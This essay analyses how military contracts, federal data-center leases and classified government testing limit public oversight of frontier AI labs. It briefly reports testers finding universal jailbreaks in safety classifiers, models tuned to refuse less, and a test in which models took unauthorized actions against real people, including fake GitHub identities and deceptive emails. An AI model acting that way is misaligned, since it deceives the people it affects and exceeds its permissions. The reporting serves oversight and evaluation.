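A lab can't monitor its model after handing it over for use on an air-gapped network. Anthropic's involvement with a new model ends with the tests that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run before approving it. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic only responds to the testers' feedback and requests. Once the model is in use, the company sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores.

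If the model gives a dangerous answer on the network, Anthropic hears about it only if somebody there reports it. Customers do report problems. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic heard about it and worked with its partners to fix the problem. But an agency is more likely to notice a refusal than a subtle mistake in a long intelligence summary.

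OpenAI says its agreement lets it check for itself that the military respects its limits. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates itself. These include classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), which OpenAI can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the users, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

| | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov on an air-gapped network | OpenAI's classified cloud, as OpenAI describes it |
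|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and answers | The lab can, within its privacy rules | The lab cannot | Cleared staff are "in the loop"; what they may read is not public |
| Risk warnings | Go to the lab | Stay with the government | Come from classifiers that OpenAI runs |
| Blocking a harmful request | Sometimes possible | Not possible through the monitoring program | Depends on safeguards over which OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
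| Telling the public about misuse | The lab may | The lab rarely knows of any | Cleared staff may not reveal classified details |

OpenAI's arrangement would be an improvement if it works as described. But a cloud can be closed off from the internet, as Amazon's data centers for the intelligence agencies are, so running in the cloud does not by itself let a lab watch how the model is used in real time. Any misuse the cleared researchers saw would probably be classified, so they could not discuss it with most of their colleagues, and the company as a whole might know little more than Anthropic does.

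Google seems to have given up more control. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Next Web reports that Google can see neither the questions nor the answers on air-gapped networks. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that more than 600 Google employees had warned their chief executive about this in a letter. Google replied that it provides access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google may be able to see more on that infrastructure, but it has not said what.

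All this makes it believable that Dario Amodei did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used the company's models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". But Anthropic had no logs to check for that strike and could only have asked the Pentagon or a contractor.

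Asking how the military uses a company's technology carries its own risk, since the Pentagon used an executive's question to a contractor as evidence against Anthropic. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of a July court hearing, Parloff (2026) describes the government's lawyer arguing that no company executive had any business questioning how and why the military used the technology. When Judge Lin asked what the executive's question was, the lawyer replied that it was not suitable for the public record.

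The public knows even less than the labs do about how the military uses their models. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, a report from a law and policy institute, says that people outside the Pentagon lack basic information about which AI systems it is adopting and whether they work. But a lab that can't see how the military uses its model can still publish how it trained that model. Secrecy can spread to development only if something from the military side comes back into the lab.

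### A model that seldom refuses

The military could affect development most directly by asking for a different model. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for one in the disputed document, numbered P00003. The document's definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", national security models that the company was to test and refine, includes the phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase comes from a draft. In a separate paper that both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI accepted a version of P00003.

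The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that The Intercept had the signed version, then retracted that confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "wires crossing", promised a full explanation and stopped replying.

OpenAI is probably telling the truth about the phrase. Records offices sometimes release the wrong file, and a false denial would be reckless when the government has promised to release the right one. OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language, whereas the Pentagon's spokesperson said only that no "active" contract contained the phrase, which leaves open whether an older contract did.

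However, the denial covers only part of the clause. The February 27 contract still has the heading about Mission Models above its blacked-out text, so OpenAI apparently still had to refine some kind of model for national security, whatever its refusal rate. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". A model could answer an analyst's questions about missiles and still refuse other requests, but outsiders cannot find out which requests it refuses.

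Anthropic had openly advertised something similar. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov as a set of models that "refuse less" when they handle classified material, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security*. A consumer chatbot should refuse to help a stranger choose targets for an airstrike, as ChatGPT does, but an air force planner has a legitimate reason to ask. Vincent also describes the models that recently arrived on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform as government-tuned.

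So military versions certainly exist, but nobody outside knows how different they are. Anthropic says in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that it based the models on feedback from government customers and put them through the same safety tests as its other models. Only people who work in classified environments can use them, so independent researchers can't repeat the tests. Yet the government's lawyer told Judge Lin in July that the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic for a special model. He may have meant that the Pentagon never asked for one built for the two disputed uses.

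If the tuning is light, tests of the commercial model still show how well the military's version reasons or writes code, but they show much less about which requests it will carry out. If a lab trained a military model from scratch, or used a large share of its research computing on one, those tests would show little about either. A system card for a government model would settle the question. Without one, a lab could publish how much computing it used on military versions, or an official tester with access to both versions could publish how far their results differ.

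### Training and testing on secrets

A lab could also train its models on secret documents. As far as the public knows, models have so far processed such documents without being trained on them. German (2026) describes the process in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. When an analyst types a question, software searches a closed library that holds only documents the analyst may see. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Many of these systems then erase the session. This process doesn't change the model, so it retains nothing from the documents.

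In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and a trial with unclassified data would come first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training would produce separate versions for military use.

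The intelligence agencies have their own reasons to be wary. They divide up their secrets so that a specialist on Iraq, for example, can't read reports from spies in China. A model trained on all of those secrets could reveal the spies' names to anyone who asked in the right way. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window".

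The risk that a model will memorize secrets should also keep secrecy from spreading to the commercial models. The Pentagon would never let a model that had memorized its secrets be sold to the public, so it would have to keep the military version separate, and the lab would keep training its main model on other data. The lab's staff might still bring back general lessons about training methods. This is conjecture, since there is no public sign that training on secret data has begun. A contract for one of the secure sites would show that it had, and the terms on what staff may take back to the lab would show whether it affects the lab's other work.

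Secret tests could influence a lab's main model more easily than secret data could, because the lab doesn't have to put any secrets into the model. Under the 2025 contracts, the labs may receive test questions based on the Pentagon's own work. If a lab used them to choose between two ways of training its next commercial model, it could announce its choice but perhaps not the test behind it, and readers of the system card would not know what the lab had been aiming for. No public evidence shows that any lab has done this. A lab could clear up the doubt by stating how many classified tests it used to decide how to train a model, without describing them.

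### Researchers with clearances

Some people at the labs now know things they can't publish. OpenAI's cleared researchers already review how nuclear scientists use its model at Los Alamos, and the Pentagon agreement adds safety and alignment researchers with clearances. OpenAI says these researchers will help improve its systems over time. People cleared for the most sensitive intelligence generally have to submit related writing for government review before they publish it, even after they leave.

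Suppose one of these researchers notices that a model invents details whenever two long reports contradict each other. The public version probably has the same fault. The researcher could reproduce it with newspaper articles and publish the results, if the reviewers agreed that they revealed nothing secret. If the reviewers refused or took six months, colleagues without clearances would have to discover the fault themselves.

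There is no public case of the government blocking a lab's safety paper in this way, and the effect is probably small while few researchers have clearances. Most faults in a model will also turn up in its commercial version, where hundreds of people can find them. The danger would grow if a lab moved its best safety researchers to military work. A single blocked paper would prove that the government does this, but it wouldn't show how often. Outsiders could judge the risk if labs published how many people on their safety teams have clearances. They could then compare how often those people publish before and after getting a clearance.

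### Findings that return to the lab

Feedback from government users reaches the labs. Anthropic used it to build Claude Gov and responds to requests from the Pentagon's testers, and the "iterative refinement" in the 2025 contracts requires it. It is unknown whether the resulting changes stay in the government versions. A company that has fixed a fault for one customer usually wants the fix in all its products. The public might then get a model whose behavior had changed for a reason the lab could not disclose. This would hardly matter for most fixes, but it would if the military had found something alarming, such as a model that misled its operators.

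Outsiders may have more to lose if such a finding never reaches the lab. OpenAI could publish 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents because it knew about them. If an agent misbehaves on an air-gapped network and the military keeps the details to itself, the lab will train its next model without knowing about the fault and pass it on to every other user. A clause requiring the Pentagon to report such incidents to the lab would greatly reduce this risk. The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract may contain one. Labs could also publish how many incidents the military reports to them each year, which would give away very little.

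The Pentagon also complains that it can't see enough of how the labs build their models. By March 24, Emil Michael had dropped the warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off and wrote only about the risk in new versions. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer argued that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it but can't look inside a frontier model, and that each update might contain a restriction the developer had not disclosed. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this is true of every frontier company.

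If the Pentagon means this, it has a reason to ask to see how Anthropic and its competitors alike train their models. It might send inspectors or require labs to list every restriction they train into a model, though there is no public evidence that it has done either. Officials would learn more about model development from either step. The public would know less only if the Pentagon classified what it learned and also stopped the labs from publishing it. Current law gives it little power to do that for a model built with private money.

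## What data centers on Energy Department land hide and show

The labs' defense contracts mostly cover copies of finished models. But a lab could train its next model in a data center on federal land, so secrecy there might hide more of its work. Companies plan to build AI data centers on several sites owned by the Department of Energy, and OpenAI has agreed to rent most of the largest one. None is running yet, but outsiders already know a lot about them because the developers need state permits, electricity and investors.

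### From sixteen sites to four

The program began in April 2025. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 sites and asked companies what they would want to build there. The department hoped construction would start by the end of that year and the data centers would be running by the end of 2027. It would provide the land through a long lease or an easement, which is a right to use land without owning it. The developer would probably pay for everything else, including upgrades to the power grid.

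The Energy Department's list of possible data center sites included science laboratories such as Fermilab, near Chicago, as well as two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, and the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the weapons. In July 2025 the department picked four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the effort "the next Manhattan Project", though the department was looking for private companies to build and run the data centers.

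The department has since scaled back its plans for Oak Ridge, and it does not seem to have announced a lease at Idaho. The largest project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was on the April list but not among the four. It is also the only one with a publicly named AI lab as its tenant.

| | Portsmouth, Ohio | Paducah, Kentucky | Savannah River, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear work | Former uranium enrichment plant | Former uranium enrichment plant | Active site that supplies tritium for weapons |
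| Data center developer | SB Energy | Brookfield | Amentum |
| Planned size | 10 gigawatts | 1.8 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| AI tenant | OpenAI, for about 8 gigawatts | None named | None named |
| Government's role | Landlord for part of the land | Landlord | Landlord, if the talks succeed |
| Degree of hosting | Commercial tenancy | Commercial tenancy | Commercial tenancy, as proposed |
| Latest public status | Land cleared, no foundations by November 10, 2026 | Developer chosen; completion due in 2031 | Lease under negotiation since July 2026 |

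A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The Portsmouth plant, near the village of Piketon, stopped enriching uranium in 2001, and the cleanup will last into the next decade. A private company, Centrus, now runs a small enrichment plant on the site using secret centrifuge technology. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land at Portsmouth to an affiliate of SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank. SB Energy agreed to pay for a faster cleanup.

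OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years, partly for "frontier training" and partly to serve customers. It expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI will rent from SB Energy, a private company that will build, own and operate the data center, partly on land it rents from the government.

Most of the campus probably won't be on federal land. The officials who broke ground in March had presented it as a project on the old plant site, but in May SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental agency for a permit to build a 10-gigawatt complex on 1,016 acres of private land nearby. A local public broadcaster asked the company whether it was planning two campuses, as Forster (2026) reports in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*. A spokesperson said there was one campus on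 both federal and private land, and that SB Energy had not settled the layout. When OpenAI signed up as a tenant, Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, still could not establish whether its first buildings would stand on the federal site. SB Energy later told investors that it expected to put a substantial majority of the buildings outside the department's property, according to Salley (2026) in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, an investigation by the local outlet J News Network.

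The government could also become part owner of the campus's power supply. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SB Energy's plan for a SoftBank affiliate to run the gas plants on behalf of a venture between the US Commerce Department and an arm of a Japanese state bank. SB Energy says it has signed no agreement with any government body about this. If the plan goes ahead, officials could learn a good deal about the campus's electricity supply, but not which models it was used to train.

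Several companies will see more of the campus than the department will as landlord. SB Energy will operate the buildings, and Nvidia will supply all the AI chips and help design and test the data center. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion in case OpenAI fails to pay its rent, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI's rivals too, and has presumably agreed to keep each customer's secrets. OpenAI would have to trust suppliers in much the same way at a purely private site.

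### What the paperwork has already shown

Public documents about Portsmouth cover different portions of the campus. The federal government's permitting website lists two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres. Ohio's environmental files from September and October show six large buildings near one road. SB Energy's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, made because the company wants to sell shares, covers 17 buildings. These figures need not conflict, because each document deals with a different part or stage of the project. But anyone who relied on the permitting website would have learned of only about an eighth of the planned buildings.

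The securities filing is the most informative. Salley found that it divides the buildings into two groups, nine with a total of 4,248 megawatts of computing capacity and eight with 3,776, which is 472 megawatts per building in both groups. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that OpenAI signed 17 leases, so it has one for each building. OpenAI can end leases under some conditions if SB Energy misses its deadlines. It also invested $500 million in SB Energy earlier in the year.

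SB Energy could disclose less if it stopped trying to sell shares. In October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until December or the following year. It was still updating its filing on November 19. Cape Fear Advisors compared the new version with the old one and noticed that a footnote describing the gas plants as "not yet financed, constructed or contracted" no longer included "contracted". Somebody has probably signed a contract, although the change doesn't show who.

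The power plants need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, which publishes its case files. One plant of 1.77 gigawatts had hearings set for December 10 and January 6. Another, of 5 gigawatts, was at an earlier stage in mid-November. Cape Fear Advisors found a third, of about 3.5 gigawatts, only in a filing with PJM, which runs the regional grid. The three total about 10.3 gigawatts, more than the 9.2 gigawatts of gas power that SB Energy tells investors about. The filings contain no explanation for the difference. Satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 showed cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings, but no foundations, so AI training there was still a long way off.

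The county's tax negotiations could also let residents follow the construction. On November 18, Pike County's commissioners approved an outline of a deal with SB Energy. Negotiators had finished the outline at 1:30 that morning, so residents had no chance to study it before the vote. Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, draws on a resident's video of the meeting, in which the presiding commissioner promised to be "absolutely transparent" and said the board was seeing the full document for the first time. But the outline isn't binding, and Pike County (2026) published it and asked for comments before signing a final agreement.

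Under the outline, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and the company would instead pay about $5.4 million a year for each one in operation. If the county received $16.2 million in these payments in September 2030, residents could work out that three buildings were operating, with room for about 1.4 gigawatts of computing. They could not tell how many chips were inside or what OpenAI was using them for.

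OpenAI has promised a yearly public report on the project's local hiring, community investment, and water and energy use. It and Nvidia also plan to publish a technical paper on keeping very large clusters of chips running reliably. Both would help outsiders gauge the site's scale. Neither promise covers how OpenAI divides the computing between training and customers. OpenAI would be just as free to conceal that on a site with no federal land.

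### Paducah

Paducah, like Portsmouth, is a former enrichment plant that the department is cleaning up. The developers say their plans there will cost more than $100 billion, all of it private money. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment company Brookfield will develop and run the data center campus, and the power company NextEra will own 2 gigawatts of new gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries at or near the site.

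Nobody has publicly named the company that will use the computers. Brookfield may not have found a tenant yet, or it may be withholding the name. At Portsmouth, five months passed between the groundbreaking and OpenAI's announcement, although Reuters had reported in June that OpenAI was in talks.

Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the agreement to supply the campus with electricity. Utilities often ask regulators to keep prices and customers' business information confidential in such cases, so the public case file might not identify the tenant. Residents should still be able to use it to learn how much power the campus needs and when.

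### Savannah River and the military bases

Savannah River is a more worrying place for outsiders. It made about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), and it still processes tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The landlord would be the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after those weapons. In July 2026 it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor that does a lot of government work, to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center (NNSA, 2026). Amentum would also build about 2 gigawatts of generation, starting with natural gas and later moving to nuclear power.

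The NNSA stressed that it had not awarded a lease. Any agreement would depend on permits and on safety and security evaluations. The agency has not said that it would use the computers itself, and its announcement describes a private development on leased land. Amentum isn't an AI lab, so the choice of tenant matters. If a lab rented the building to serve ordinary customers, outsiders might lose little visibility. But the site would also suit a lab that wanted a secured enclave for weapons scientists, because it already has cleared workers, guards and a likely customer.

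The site covers 310 square miles, so the developers could build miles from the nearest public road. By contrast, reporters can photograph a data center beside an Ohio farm from the farmer's field.

In October 2025 the Air Force also invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres for AI data centers at five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. A private data center on a base would again be a commercial tenancy, unless the Air Force bought its computing for secret work. But the public couldn't enter the base without permission to see it.

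### What federal ownership changes in law

A developer who leases federal land may avoid some of the local procedures that make a private project visible, most obviously zoning hearings, where residents can see the plans and question the developer in public. Local zoning boards can't normally stop the federal government from building on its own land, but the position of a private tenant is less clear. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let a state require an environmental permit from a private company mining on federal land, but assumed, without deciding, that the state could not dictate how the land was used. A developer could use that distinction between environmental rules and land-use rules to argue that it needs no zoning hearing. The department seems to have known that this mattered to companies, because it asked them in its 2025 request what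 kinds of zoning and "permitting jurisdictions" they would favor. Much of rural Ohio has no zoning, however, so little public scrutiny may be lost at Portsmouth.

Taxes probably matter more there. Forster reports that SB Energy would not have to pay property tax on the old plant site because the Energy Department owns it. If SB Energy had put the whole campus there, the county would have had less to bargain with, and residents might have had no payments to count. Land records would also have been less useful. Forster could name the owners of the farmland SB Energy wanted to buy, but the public record of a federal site may show only that the government owns it.

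State inspectors mostly keep their powers. Congress requires federal facilities to follow many state pollution rules, and South Carolina regulates the radioactive waste tanks at Savannah River. Utility cases should also continue, since the Department of Energy expected developers on its land to meet state and local requirements for electricity. But inspectors may need an escort, and the president can exempt federal facilities from some pollution laws in the "paramount interest" of the country. Presidents have repeatedly used such a power to protect secrets about the Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. That power was written for the government's own facilities, so it would suit a classified AI program much better than a data center that SB Energy owns.

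The government can keep people away from a site more easily than a private owner can. Trespassing on an Energy Department site can be a federal crime. The Atomic Energy Act also makes it a crime to photograph an installation without permission from inside the property or from an aircraft, but only if the president has designated the installation as needing that protection. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration banned drones from flying low over seven of the department's sites, including facilities at Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho, but not Portsmouth or Paducah. A journalist with a drone would therefore have a much better chance of following construction at Portsmouth and Paducah, both former enrichment plants.

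None of these rules prevents satellites from photographing the site. The government can restrict what American satellite companies photograph through their licenses, but it has no such control over foreign companies. A foreign state with its own satellites would therefore lose almost no information if the data center moved onto the department's land. Local reporters, who discovered the private land and the tax deal at Portsmouth, would lose the most.

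### Environmental reviews and their exemptions

Building on federal land can also make a project more visible. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and leasing land for a huge data center would normally count as one. A developer on private land may not need a federal review.

At Portsmouth, the review comes mainly from the private land. SB Energy needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill in some streams and wetlands. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, its notice to federal permitting officials, the company wrote that it was not asking for the Energy Department's help with permits. It also disclosed that the project would cover about 2,700 acres of private land and that officials were checking for rare bats. Key parts of the federal review were scheduled for completion in late December 2026, according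 to Data Center Frontier. Ohio's environmental agency had found SB Energy's water filing incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. Outsiders should learn more about the layout from the answers.

A building on dry, already developed federal land might need no wetlands permit. The Energy Department's decision to lease the land might then be the only reason for a federal review, and the department would decide how thorough that review should be. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to find more "categorical exclusions" (types of project that can skip a detailed study) for data centers. SB Energy told the permitting officials that its project did not qualify for a shortened review. Smaller projects might qualify, and the public could then lose the maps and estimates that a full study would contain.

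Secrecy can also keep an environmental study from the public. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), opponents of a Navy weapons depot wanted a study of the risks of storing nuclear weapons there. The Supreme Court ruled that the Navy did not have to publish one, because it could neither confirm nor deny that it would store them there. An agency might make the same argument for a classified AI program, but the argument would be hard to apply to a commercial campus that OpenAI has announced on its website.

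### What a lease could require

When the government leases out land, it can attach conditions that a private landowner never would. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure called for evaluating the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. President Trump revoked the order that July. If its terms had gone into the leases, a lab that moved onto federal land could have become more visible to officials without telling the public anything new.

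When it announced the Portsmouth lease, the Department of Energy mentioned payments for the cleanup but no right to inspect the data center or test models trained there. Reporters could request the lease under the Freedom of Information Act, though the department could withhold confidential business terms.

In its 2025 request, the department asked whether research would take place at the data centers, which of its own data would help companies train new models, and whether those companies would share computing with its scientists. A lease with such arrangements would make the government a research partner or customer as well as a landlord. If the department's data were secret, the tenant would need at least a secured enclave. No such arrangement has been made public at Portsmouth. Any conditions in the department's lease would apply only to land it owns, so they would not cover most of OpenAI's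 buildings if SB Energy puts them on private farmland, as it expects to.

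## Who is told when the public is not

Federal officials already test AI models before release, and the labs brief them on what is coming next. This access doesn't depend on the labs leasing government land. The public might reasonably rely on the people who see this information to watch the labs if those people were independent of the companies and free to raise the alarm. But government testers have told the public much less since June 2026, and the legislators, inspectors and employees who might fill the gap all work under serious limits.

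### The testers at the Commerce Department

The government's main AI testing unit is a small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in the fall of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

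OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the center test their models. On May 5, 2026, the center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Officials can examine a model before the public gets it but do not block releases, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Companies may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). The center's testers can therefore find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, which people who test the released product can only estimate.

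This kind of testing can help the public even if nobody publishes the results. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, versions of their safety classifiers that outsiders couldn't get. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defenses.

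The center used to publish some of its evaluations. In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause publication, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Within weeks, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" and argued that open findings help the whole research field.

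Both evaluations Budd cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The center and the British institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, but the center's later reports concentrated on Chinese models. So the pause may have deprived the public of more information about Chinese labs than about American ones.

Some of the center's work still reaches the public. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. On average they got about half right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful purpose. In November the center asked for comments on a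 draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

So the government is willing to discuss how to test models, but not how particular American models scored. Scale keeps its questions secret because developers' models could learn the answers from a published test. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not the scores.

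Meanwhile, Americans have learned about American models from the British government. In the British institute's tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the institute published these results and admitted that it didn't fully understand them.

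The American center would find it hard to be so frank. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring it more influence and money. But in April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

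### The June order and the secret threshold

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the intelligence agencies a much larger role in testing AI models. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

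A lab that takes part first asks whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The lab and the government choose those partners together. The public may wait longer than the partners do. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it doesn't require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public.

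The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details in a voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said they had met the deadline, but it declined to publish the framework, which the order does not classify. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials explained the finished version to a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Everyone else, including allied governments, would have to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

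Some details leaked. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. During the review, a submitted model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. If that is accurate, the government would be restricting internal deployment for up to a month, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

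The NSA and its partner agencies see a model's results. The lab that built the model sees them "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the government. Most lab employees have no security clearance, so a safety researcher may not be allowed to know which threshold their own model crossed. A lab might want to publish its result in a system card, as labs have done with earlier government tests, but the nondisclosure terms that would allow or forbid this are in the unpublished framework. The order gives policymakers no right to see anything.

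Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, because a list of which models can break into which systems would help criminals. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners or the protections for the labs' intellectual property. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that the public also "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks," so outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was easy.

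People who rarely agree about regulation have objected. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the government would not release the reasoning behind its decisions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right asked in September for the framework to be published, and describes the advantage for large companies that have read the rules. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026). Conner also asks whether it stops labs from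 sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Americans could lose the British reports too.

The government has already acted on an assessment without explaining it. When it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the episode told PBS that few specifics were known. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the government was right.

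### A judge that is also a customer

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, an arrangement in which nobody outside would catch a mistake. The NSA was among the agencies that began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, so it now judges models it may want to use. It is also part of the Pentagon, which has spent most of the year fighting Anthropic in court.

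The federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers have staff with security clearances and don't take money from AI developers, but they depend on the Pentagon for contracts, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the government. The federation's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, seems easier. A company that was turned down could then at least see why.

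The White House has since given the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence will lead a new federal AI task force that also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. Intelligence officials are used to advising the president in private, and warning the public is a small part of their job.

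### What the disclosure laws require

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require AI companies to disclose information, whether or not the White House wants them to. All three have exceptions for national security.

| Law | What companies must publish | What only officials get | National security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months; reports of serious incidents | Companies may black out what they must to protect "the national security of the United States" |
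| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and similar reports | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | Similar; the version passed in 2025 protected "information otherwise controlled by state or federal law" |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents; for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports | Exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |

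The California exception requires a company that blacks something out to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and to keep the full text for five years. A reader would therefore usually know that something was missing.

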